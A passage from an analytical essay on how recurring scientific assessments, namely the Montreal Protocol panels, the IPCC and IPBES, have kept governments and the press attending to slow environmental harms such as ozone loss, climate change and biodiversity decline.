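The stronger lesson about recurring attention comes from what happened after 1987. Article 6 of the Protocol requires the parties (the governments that have joined it) to assess their control measures at least every four years from 1990, using available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. Each major report therefore leads to a scheduled decision, in which delegates have to consider whether the existing limits are still adequate, even if the public has lost interest.

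Another rule makes it easier for the parties to act on the assessments. They can use an "adjustment" to tighten limits on a chemical that the Montreal Protocol already covers, and the adjustment binds every party without new national ratification. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify.

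The first round of assessments worked quickly. In 1987 the parties had planned to halve CFCs. The panels reported in 1989, and in London in June 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries forward to 1996.

Three panels now serve the parties. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the gases that affect it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers how ultraviolet radiation affects health, ecosystems and materials. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel examines which substitutes work, what they cost and how quickly industry can adopt them.

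A full scientific assessment takes about two years. For the 2026 edition, NOAA lists a discussion paper in 2024, second drafts in January 2026, external review in April, a meeting in Geneva in July to settle the executive summary, and delivery of the full report on 31 December. Scientists control the wording throughout, unlike with the IPCC's summaries. Between editions, the panel's co-chairs can bring emerging issues to the parties' meetings, according to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026).

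The scientists also present their findings in a form that helps delegates make decisions. In the 2022 assessment, as NOAA presents it, the panel calculated what particular measures would achieve. Ending the remaining use of methyl bromide, a pesticide, to treat traded goods would return ozone-destroying gases over the middle latitudes to their 1980 level two years sooner. Emissions of dichloromethane, an industrial solvent that the Protocol does not control, deplete ozone by about one Dobson unit on a global average. The panel does not recommend action on either chemical.

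The parties may still decline. The panel had also described the methyl bromide option in previous assessments, but the exemption remains. Under Article 6, a question can return to the agenda every four years, but governments do not have to change their decision.

### The technology panel

Parson considered the technology panel the main reason the controls tightened so fast. In the 1970s, outside experts who tried to judge whether industry could replace CFCs depended on companies for information, and the companies had little reason to provide it. The Protocol changed their incentives, because a firm that knew limits were coming gained from helping to write a report that would inform later limits. Its engineers learned what competitors were doing, could steer the parties away from impractical rules, and might find customers for their own alternatives.

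The panel's members, many of them from industry, examined the uses of CFCs one by one. They described the available options, and the engineers among them often went home and solved the problems they had met to assess. Electronics companies, for example, had insisted that they needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. Within a few years, many had switched to water-based cleaning or changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

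These findings gave governments the confidence to tighten the limits, which gave more companies a reason to develop substitutes. In 1989 the experts had already judged it feasible to cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. Parson found that worldwide use of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by nearly 95% within ten years, faster than even the boldest forecasts.

Relying on industry is also risky, since a company can use its expertise to exaggerate how hard a chemical is to replace. Methyl bromide is the most troubling example. Brian Gareau argued in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that American strawberry growers and their government used claims about the economic cost of alternatives to keep exemptions well after the 2005 deadline. The panel seems to have worked best in sectors where some companies wanted to sell the alternative.

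### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

The most serious test of the system came from CFC-11, a chemical that the parties thought they had dealt with. Manufacturers once used it to make insulating foam, but countries had reported almost no production since about 2006. The gas lasts around 50 years in the atmosphere, so without new emissions about 2% of it should disappear each year. A slower decline means that something is still releasing it. Some emissions were expected because old foam and refrigerators leak, but these should have diminished as the equipment aged.

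Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Using NOAA's measurements from remote sites, they estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. A change in air circulation could have explained part of the slowdown. But they concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, and the CFC-11 reaching Mauna Loa in Hawaii came with other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

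The paper appeared in May 2018. In July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, reported that Chinese foam companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Delegates discussed the problem at a meeting in Vienna that month. In November the parties formally asked the science and technology panels to report on the emissions and their likely sources.

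Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from stations on islands in South Korea and Japan to attribute about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China inspected foam makers and took action against illegal producers. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their 2008 to 2012 level.

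The response took about three years from the first paper to confirmation that emissions had fallen, which is fast for an international problem. A monitoring network and a handful of scientists detected the emissions, not the four-yearly assessment, and campaigners helped identify the users. The Protocol supplied an audience that already met several times a year, panels that could take on the question immediately, and an existing commitment that everyone could judge the emissions against.

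Researchers traced at least 40% to 60% of the global rise to eastern China but could not locate the rest, because much of the world has no monitoring station close enough. In November 2026 the parties were still discussing new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on the arrangements, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Protocol.

### The 2026 assessment and the recovery dates

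The science panel had published its 55-page executive summary by early November 2026, and the full report was due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The new edition's scope has grown well beyond CFCs to include the effects of injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet.

According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the last full edition, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. When NOAA announced its 2026 measurements of the hole, it expected recovery "by later this century". The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts recovery in the 2070s.

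New research suggests that recovery could come later. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5% escapes. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery* (2026) estimates that leakage is typically 3.6% of production and could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery* gives the delay as from 2066 to 2073. The 2022 assessment also used 2066, but for the Antarctic, and expected the middle latitudes to recover by about 2040. The two projections therefore appear to define recovery differently, so simply adding seven years to the Antarctic date would be a mistake.

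At the parties' November meeting in Kigali, recurring attention to undramatic news led to modest steps. The panels described a gap between the emissions of HFC-23 (a powerful greenhouse gas) that countries report and those that scientists observe in the air. This resembles the CFC-11 problem, but the parties responded more mildly, encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking the science panel for more analysis.

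The technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion in funding for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat describes this as adequate, but it is little more than half the panel's lowest estimate. To save resources, the parties also shortened one of the next year's meetings for a trial period and reduced some of the panel's reporting duties. None of this threatens the system yet, but regular meetings and assessments cost money, and governments can gradually cut them back.

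### Why ozone was easier to assess than most slow harms

Assessors could follow ozone loss through one measurable quantity. Scientists had been recording it at Halley since the 1950s, before anyone suspected CFCs, so they had a baseline. The measurements still need interpretation. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, mainly because of an unusually strong polar vortex. The larger hole was not evidence that the treaty had failed, since NASA's Paul Newman estimated that it could have been one to two million square miles larger still if ozone-depleting chemicals had remained at their 2000 peak.

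The cause of ozone loss was also unusually specific. CFCs have almost no natural sources, so their presence in the air is evidence of manufacture, and chemists could test the proposed reactions in a laboratory and then in the stratosphere. The science panel could therefore move from reporting ozone loss to attributing it to this group of chemicals within three years of the hole's discovery. Anyone assessing the loss of human influence over institutions would have neither an agreed measure nor a single cause of this kind.

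Few companies made CFCs. The United States had five producers, and DuPont alone supplied about a quarter of the world market, so decisions by a few companies could eliminate a large share of the supply. Illegal CFC-11 production was harder to stop because many small foam companies could use the gas, but atmospheric measurements showed roughly where it was coming from.

Substitutes were less available than people now tend to remember. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed serious work only when controls looked probable again. The prospect of limits helped prompt the development of alternatives, which then made stricter limits affordable. Some of those alternatives caused a new problem. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not destroy ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce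 them. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment's estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Ozone was by then recovering, but the parties could take on the new problem because the panels and annual meetings already existed.

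## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Climate change is much harder to blame on anyone than ozone loss. A few companies made most CFCs, but nearly every farm, factory and household adds greenhouse gases to the atmosphere, and the damage builds up over generations. The IPCC has nevertheless settled the most basic question, which is whether people have warmed the planet. It could not tell in 1990, but by 2021 it stated this as a fact in a text approved by governments that included large oil exporters. The IPCC has been less successful at drawing political attention. Its reports have helped to start negotiations and prompt new laws, but press coverage seems to depend more on summits and campaigners than on assessments.

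### From outline to approved summary

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to cut emissions. In each assessment cycle, every group writes a long volume with a short summary for policymakers, and a synthesis report combines the results.

Governments control the start of the process. Under the rules of the IPCC (2013), each report should begin with a scoping meeting, at which experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected scientific officers nominate the participants. The governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report, and agree on its scope, outline, timetable and budget. A government can therefore try to keep a subject out of the report before writing begins.

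The officers of each working group choose the authors from lists that governments and observer organisations supply, and can add other experts whose publications they know. They have to aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of new and experienced authors. Each team should have at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more.

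IPCC reports go through three rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and governments alone comment on the final draft of the summary. Reviewers sent 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment, which ended in 2023, according to the IPCC (2024). The volume on physical science drew 78,007 of these, only 3,158 of them in the last round. Authors must give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and answers.

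The last step sets the IPCC apart. Delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line, which the IPCC (2024) calls "approval". They only "accept" the chapters, which means endorsing them as a balanced account without discussing each line. Live Science explains that every line of the summary needs the consensus of all the governments present, and that the authors can veto text they consider inaccurate. A government can therefore get a sentence removed even if it is accurate.

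This power matters because few people read further than the summary. *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on these sessions, describes how its sentences are reused in ministers' speeches, news coverage and negotiations. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland wanted the synthesis summary in 2023 to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out. In 2014, delegates approving the summary on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped emissions by countries' income, although the underlying report kept such data. Both disputes were about responsibility, which governments seem to find harder to agree on than the physical changes.

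Supporters of the procedure reply that governments cannot easily dispute findings they have approved. This is broadly true, but approval does not always commit governments to supporting the findings later. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate summit in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the summit "welcome" the report.

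### The confidence language of 2010

IPCC authors also need a common way to express uncertainty. By 2010 they had used fixed terms for years, though not consistently. The 2007 assessment also contained several embarrassing errors, including a baseless claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. *An Open Letter from Scientists in the United States* (2010) argued that the handful of mistakes did not undermine the main conclusions. An independent review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, nevertheless recommended changes to how authors reported uncertainty.

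*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) turned these recommendations into instructions. Authors first judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then judge whether agreement is low, medium or high. These two judgments together determine what they can say about their certainty.

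| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No fixed rule | No fixed rule | Confidence or probability if possible |
| Low agreement | Only the terms for evidence and agreement | No fixed rule | Confidence or probability if possible |

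Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It is a judgement of whether a finding is valid, not a percentage. Authors may give different confidence levels to two findings with the same ratings for evidence and agreement, but confidence should generally rise with both. They should include low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern and explain why they included them.

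When authors can estimate a probability, from measurements, models or expert opinion, they can use a second set of terms.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" (95–100%) and "more likely than not" (over 50%). They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know.

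The IPCC's findings on hurricanes show why this distinction matters. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) recounts that the 2007 assessment found it "likely" that intense tropical cyclones had become more active in some regions since 1970, but only "more likely than not" that people had contributed to the trend, a chance little better than even. In a 2012 special report, under the new guidance, the IPCC expressed "low confidence" in attributing such changes to people. That rating described the strength of the evidence and did not mean that a human contribution was improbable.

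Mastrandrea and colleagues gave further advice that would help any assessment of a slow, disputed harm. If one finding depends on another, authors should judge them separately, because a cause can be doubtful while its consequences, if it occurred, would be fairly certain. If nobody can measure something properly, authors should explain what governs it and which indicators to watch, without assigning a confidence level. They should also report on outcomes that are improbable but very damaging. Since groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, each author could write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

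### The finding on human influence, 1990 to 2021

The finding that people are warming the planet grew firmer with each assessment.

| Report | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural, and clear detection of human influence was unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years |
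| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century |
| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century |
| 2021 | "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" |

The 1990 report stated with certainty that emissions were adding to greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and that this would warm the surface. Scientists could not yet separate the resulting warming from natural swings in temperature.

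The IPCC's 1995 report concluded, tentatively, that "the balance of evidence suggests" a human influence on climate. Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, treated the report as having found strong evidence of that influence, which is firmer than the report's own wording. Delegates at the approval session in Madrid argued at length over the sentence, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted it. Afterwards Ben Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter, revised its text in response to comments and to match the summary. Industry groups accused him of tampering with the science, although the IPCC's rules allow changes for consistency. The rules now require authors to list such changes in writing. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to IPCC reports, told Brysse and colleagues that the attacks on Santer had made later authors more cautious.

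The evidence improved considerably after that. As the planet kept warming, the signal stood out more clearly from natural variation. Researchers also looked for patterns that would distinguish one cause from another. For example, a brighter sun should warm both the stratosphere and the surface, but the stratosphere had cooled while the surface warmed, as greenhouse theory predicts.

The 2021 sentence addresses whether people have warmed the planet, while the three reports before it addressed how much of the warming people had caused, so the statements are not quite comparable. On how much, the 2021 report gave a best estimate of 1.07°C of human-caused warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. The observed warming was 1.06°C, so people had probably caused about all of it.

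Governments with opposed interests were able to approve such a statement, which is encouraging for efforts to address other slow harms. As with ozone, though, the assessors could rely on measurements and a testable physical mechanism. Agreement also took 31 years, during which the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly 60%. Governments began to negotiate before they had full certainty, but opponents of emission cuts could point to the remaining doubt for most of those 31 years.

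### Whether the reports err towards caution

Some climate scientists think the search for consensus makes the IPCC understate the danger. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that consensus had mattered most when governments still doubted the science, but that governments now needed to know more about the extreme possibilities it might exclude.

Their main example was sea level. The 2007 summary projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The range included the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers and the gradual response of the ice sheets, but not the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would start flowing into the sea much faster. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. In the extracts that Grist published, Oppenheimer and colleagues pointed out that the range for 2100 had become narrower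 than in 2001, with a lower upper limit, even though new observations had made scientists less sure about the ice sheets.

Brysse and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, later examined how this happened. When the IPCC wrote its 2007 report, it knew that its ice-sheet models had failed to reproduce recent changes. It could have used the models anyway, with warnings, presented several rougher estimates, or described its range as a probable minimum. Instead, it calculated what it could calculate reasonably well, assumed that ice flow would stay about as it was, and added a written caveat. Brysse and colleagues thought this choice was inherently less alarming than the alternatives.

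Five scientists who had worked on the report defended it in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon, Alley and colleagues, 2008). They called several of the criticisms misleading and pointed to the passages in the summary that described the risk from the ice sheets. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that people quote numbers from a prominent table and ignore the qualifications around them. The figure of 59 cm had indeed often appeared in public debate with no caveat. Solomon and her colleagues were right that the summary disclosed the gap, but the critics had the better argument about how the summary's intended readers, people in a hurry, would read it.

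Brysse and colleagues claimed more broadly that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They reviewed several comparisons of IPCC projections with later events. The 2001 report projected sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the actual rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 mm. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than the models in the 2007 report simulated. None of the IPCC's projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

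Brysse and colleagues argued that scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for dull ones because they regard restraint as part of objectivity. Critics also punish scientists more for overstating a threat than for understating it. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too undramatic. The climate modeller James Hansen (2007) suspected that money also played a part, because scientists who preached caution seemed to have been more successful at winning research funds.

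The evidence for a general bias is weaker than the evidence about sea level. The comparisons drew on overlapping data, so they are not independent tests. Temperature projections were mostly about right, and those from 1990 were too high. One of the comparisons, by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., found that the 1990 report also overestimated sea-level rise. Even if the bias is real, nobody can say how much readers should correct for it.

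Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* compares three decades of satellite measurements with projections from the mid-1990s. The IPCC had projected a rise of about 8 cm over 30 years, and the actual rise was about 9 cm. However, the projection underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by about 2 cm, so other errors must have partly offset this one.

The IPCC has also changed its practice. Its 2013 report included faster ice flow and gave higher projections, which *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise* (Abraham, 2013) took as confirmation that the earlier ones had been too low. In 2021 the IPCC added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. It reported this separately from its likely range, so readers could see both the expected outcome and the dangerous one. *Without Emissions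 Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (ICCI, 2026), a summary of new research, warns that ice-sheet models still miss some processes and urges the IPCC to keep reporting extreme risks in its next assessment.

### What drives press coverage

A report can influence policy only if somebody notices it. In *What drives media attention for climate change?*, Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt (2013) calculated the share of articles about climate change in two leading newspapers each from Australia, Germany and India for every month from 1996 to 2010. They then used regression analysis to see which factors were associated with a rise in that share, including the weather, political events, the activities of campaign groups, scientific publications, and cultural events such as film premieres.

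UN climate summits and the activities of large environmental groups such as Greenpeace strongly increased coverage in all three countries, according to the researchers' own summary, *Climate change coverage* (Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt, 2013). The release of IPCC reports affected coverage only in Germany, and ordinary scientific publications had no effect in any of the three countries. Weather had surprisingly little effect. Floods raised coverage only in Germany, most likely because of one disastrous flood in 2002.

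This is fairly strong evidence that summits bring attention back, but weaker evidence that reports do not. The IPCC completed only two full assessments in those 15 years, in 2001 and 2007, so the analysis had few months in which an effect could show up, whereas summits took place nearly every year. Reports may also bring attention back indirectly, by giving delegates and campaigners something to argue about at summits. A regression that treats reports and summits as separate causes would tend to attribute that effect to the summits.

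Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer also studied a wider group of newspapers, from 27 countries, in *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World*. Climate change accounted for an average of 0.62% of articles between 1997 and 2009, or about one in 160. In most countries coverage rose steeply in 2006 and 2007 and stayed high until the end of 2009. The IPCC published its Fourth Assessment in 2007 and shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore. But Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and a British government review of the economics of climate change had come out in 2006, and governments were preparing for the Copenhagen summit of December 2009. The Fourth Assessment may have contributed to the rise, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the other events.

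The IPCC may waste some of the attention it gets by publishing its assessments in three parts. Saffron O'Neill and colleagues (2015), in *Dominant frames in legacy and social media coverage of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, studied coverage in British and American newspapers, television and Twitter. The first volume, on physical science, came out in September 2013, and journalists often presented it as a contest over whether the science was settled. The second, on impacts, followed in March 2014 and produced more stories about disaster and security. The third, on cutting emissions, was the most useful for deciding what to do, but it appeared just two weeks after the second and received far less coverage than either. O'Neill and colleagues thought the three-part sequence was partly responsible, along with a shortage of accessible stories and pictures.

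Some of the IPCC's natural allies criticized the writing. In *A failure in communicating the impact of new findings*, a post on a blog by climate scientists, rasmus (2013) was disappointed with how the summary of the first volume presented the science. The complaint is understandable, since delegates negotiate the text line by line and mainly want each sentence to be safe.

### The report on 1.5°C

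The special report of October 2018 was more successful. Governments had asked for it at the Paris summit of 2015, where they agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. According to the report, a path to this limit with little or no overshoot would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Newspapers presented 2030 as a deadline, and "12 years" to avoid catastrophe became a slogan. *Now or Never* (Maxwell Boykoff and Olivia Pearman, 2019) examined how news coverage had shaped such deadlines.

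The slogan was misleading, since the report described the cuts required to meet one target and did not predict a catastrophe in 2030. Still, the slogan gave a slow problem a date, which such problems usually lack. But early coverage was patchy. Media Matters for America, a group that monitors the American press, found that 28 of the country's 50 largest newspapers did not mention the report on their home pages the morning after publication.

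School strikes kept the report in public discussion for much longer. The Swedish schoolgirl Greta Thunberg had begun her strike in August 2018, two months before the report was published, but the strikers soon adopted it. When Thunberg appeared before the US Congress in September 2019, she submitted the report in place of a prepared statement and asked members to listen to the scientists. By then millions of people had joined the strikes. The report would almost certainly have faded faster without them, though it is hard to say whether it helped them grow.

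The report's clearest lasting effect was in British law, and it shows that a report can achieve more through an institution that has to respond than through a month of headlines. A week after publication, ministers asked the Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser, to reconsider the country's emissions target in light of the report. In May 2019 the committee recommended net zero emissions by 2050, and in June Parliament wrote this into law, replacing a target of an 80% cut. The protests that spring probably made the vote easier, but the request came before them, and an existing law had already created both the target and a committee to revise it.

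Earlier reports had similar effects on treaties. Oppenheimer and colleagues credited the First Assessment with helping to start negotiations on the UN climate convention of 1992, and the Second with contributing to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Governments were already preparing to negotiate, and the assessments changed what they could plausibly claim about the science, so neither effect depended on sustained public interest.

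### The timetable dispute and the American withdrawal

The Paris Agreement gave the IPCC a regular role in climate policy, somewhat like that of the scheduled reviews under the ozone treaty. Every five years governments hold a "global stocktake" of their progress, and IPCC reports are among its main sources. The first stocktake ended in 2023 and the second is due in 2028.

For that reason, governments disputed the timetable of the Seventh Assessment. Small island states, many of the poorest countries and the European Union wanted all three working groups to finish in time for the 2028 stocktake. A group that included India, China and Saudi Arabia wanted more time, arguing that a rushed schedule would exclude research from developing countries and leave their officials too little time for review. Both positions have some merit, since a late report would miss the decision it was meant to inform,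 while a hurried one would lose legitimacy with governments that already felt underrepresented. A stocktake without new findings would also suit some oil exporters. Under the consensus rule, any government could block the timetable as well as the text. Governments failed to agree on the timetable at several sessions, including those in Hangzhou in February 2025 and Lima that October.

The United States has meanwhile largely left the process. The Trump administration kept its officials away from the Hangzhou session and ended its support for the staff of the working group on cutting emissions. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, the UN climate convention and the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity. It is unclear whether the order affects the country's formal membership of the IPCC, because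 IPCC rules count every country in the UN or WMO as a member, and the order did not take the United States out of either. In practice, the American government stops paying, nominating authors and attending approval sessions.

American scientists can still take part, because the working groups may choose authors whom observer organisations nominate or whose work the groups already know. In 2025 an alliance of American universities put forward candidates after the government declined to. American funding will be harder to replace, as the United States had long been one of the IPCC's largest funders. With the United States absent from the approval sessions, its delegates can no longer weaken a sentence, as EcoWatch reports they did in 2023, or defend one against other governments.

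## The biodiversity assessments

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, is the closest copy of the IPCC, but its subject is harder to assess. Climate scientists can follow global temperature and trace most of the change to greenhouse gases. Biodiversity, the variety of living things, declines for many reasons in many places, and scientists have no single agreed measure of it. The loss of human influence over institutions is hard to assess for the same reasons, so IPBES is a fair test of whether copying the IPCC's form is enough. It has reached firm conclusions about a diffuse harm but has had more trouble getting people to notice them.

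### How governments set it up

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, finished in 2005, had no permanent body to repeat it. In June 2010, governments meeting in Busan, South Korea, agreed that one should be set up, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). The UN General Assembly took note of their agreement, but according to IPBES this did not make the platform a UN body. In April 2012, 94 governments founded it in Panama City by a resolution that was not legally binding. In a European Commission presentation, *From establishment to operationalisation*, Koetz (2012) described the outcome as agreement on the "bare minimum".

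As in the IPCC, the member governments of IPBES decide the scope of each assessment, approve its summary and accept its chapters. IPBES also has some duties that the IPCC largely lacks, such as training people in poorer countries and helping officials use its findings.

The Convention on Biological Diversity, the main UN treaty on the subject, invited IPBES to prepare a global assessment. IPBES expected it to help governments replace the treaty's Aichi targets, 20 goals that ran until 2020. Like the ozone assessments, the report was therefore meant to inform a scheduled decision. According to *A million threatened species?*, a defence of the report by Purvis, one of its authors, experts from over 60 countries worked on it for three years and drew on more than 15,000 papers. Governments approved the summary in Paris in May 2019.

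The Global Assessment ranked the causes of decline. Changes in the use of land and sea had done the most damage, followed by direct exploitation (such as fishing and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species. In place of a single measure, it tracked 18 kinds of benefit that people get from nature and found that 14 had declined since 1970, while others, such as farm output, had grown.

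The assessments also addressed structural causes, including trade, consumption and the way governments make decisions. The approved summary called for "transformative change" in economies and societies, and said this "can expect opposition from those with interests vested in the status quo". Government approval therefore does not always remove structural findings, although governments can approve this sentence more easily because it does not identify the opponents.

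### The figure of one million species

The assessment's best-known finding was that around one million animal and plant species face extinction. This figure came from a fairly simple calculation based on the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which classes a species as threatened if it is Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered. About 25% of species are threatened on average across the groups that IUCN has assessed. The share appeared lower for insects, so the assessment used 10% for them.

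| | Estimated species | Share threatened | Threatened species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 5.5 million | 10% | 550,000 |
| Other animals and plants | 2.6 million | 25% | 650,000 |
| Total | 8.1 million | | 1.2 million |

Purvis gives 625,000 for the second row, apparently a slip. He also puts insects at 75% of all species, but 5.5 million is 68% of 8.1 million. Using 75% throughout would give a total of about 1.1 million. Neither discrepancy matters much, because the authors rounded the total to one million.

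The assumptions matter more. Scientists have named only about 1.7 million animal and plant species, so most of those in the calculation are unknown. The total of 8.1 million comes from a 2011 paper by Camilo Mora and colleagues. In well-studied groups, the number of families in each order, genera in each family and species in each genus follows a consistent pattern, which they used to estimate how many species remain to be found in less studied groups.

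Purvis acknowledged in *How did IPBES Estimate '1 Million Species At Risk of Extinction'* that other methods give estimates from 3 million to over 100 million species, with most of the recent careful ones between 5 and 20 million. If the proportions in the table stayed the same, about 740,000 species would be threatened out of 5 million, or about 3 million out of 20 million.

The 10% figure for insects rested on limited evidence, mainly dragonflies worldwide and bees, butterflies and some beetles in Europe. *A multi-taxon analysis of European Red Lists reveals major threats to biodiversity* (Hochkirch, Bilz and colleagues, 2023) later examined 14,669 European species and found that 24% of the invertebrates were threatened. Using that rate for insects raises the total from one million to about 2 million. The rate may be too high for insects, because the sample reflected funders' priorities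 and included freshwater molluscs, 59% of which were threatened. But the global and European rates for dragonflies were almost identical. The evidence suggests that one million was more likely too low than too high.

Most early critics instead suggested that the figure overstated the danger. In *One million species facing extinction?*, a column in the British magazine Spiked, Lyons (2019) complained that it lacked context, such as the proportion of known species at risk. Others pointed out that scientists had recorded fewer than 900 extinctions since 1500. Purvis replied that proving an extinction takes long searches, which biologists make for very few species. Among mammals and birds, which they watch more closely, about 1.5% of species have disappeared since 1500, a rate at least tens of times higher than normal.

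The report also estimated that over 500,000 land species have too little habitat left to survive in the long run. *U.N. Says 1 Million Species Will Go Extinct*, an article in the American libertarian magazine Reason, noted that some researchers think the usual method of predicting extinctions from the area of habitat destroyed considerably overestimates them. This is a reasonable objection to the 500,000 estimate, but the figure of one million does not depend on that method. The article's headline, that a million species "will go extinct" without fundamental change, was also too certain, since Purvis wrote only that they are likely to die out unless people reduce the pressures on them.

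"Threatened" covers a wide range of danger. Purvis wrote that even a Vulnerable species has at least a 10% chance of extinction within 100 years. IUCN uses that threshold, but a species can also qualify because its numbers are falling or its range is small. Nobody has to calculate a probability in those cases, so the figure is best read as the number of species in trouble.

The summary for policymakers was reasonably open about these limits. It called the insect share "tentative" and labelled the total "established but incomplete", which in IPBES's terms means that experts generally agree but have few studies or only imprecise ones. The other three terms IPBES uses for the state of knowledge are "well established", "unresolved" and "inconclusive". But the press release from IPBES (2019) announced "1,000,000 species threatened with extinction" without the label. When the United States announced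 its withdrawal in January 2026, IPBES chair David Obura told Dialogue Earth that "more than 1 million species" faced extinction. The IPCC's figure for sea-level rise was likewise repeated without its caveats.

IPBES also made the figure harder to defend by publishing the summary months before the chapters. Readers could not see the full calculation, so Purvis had to explain it in separate articles. He was right about most of the science, but he also discussed his critics' motives, which was unlikely to reassure readers who wanted to check the figure.

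### Less coverage than climate change

In *Our House Is Burning*, Legagneux, Casajus and colleagues (2018) counted articles about biodiversity and climate change in 12 American, British and Canadian newspapers from 1991 to 2016. The two received about equal coverage until 2000. Climate change received 3.3 times as much coverage as biodiversity over the whole period, and about eight times as much by 2016.

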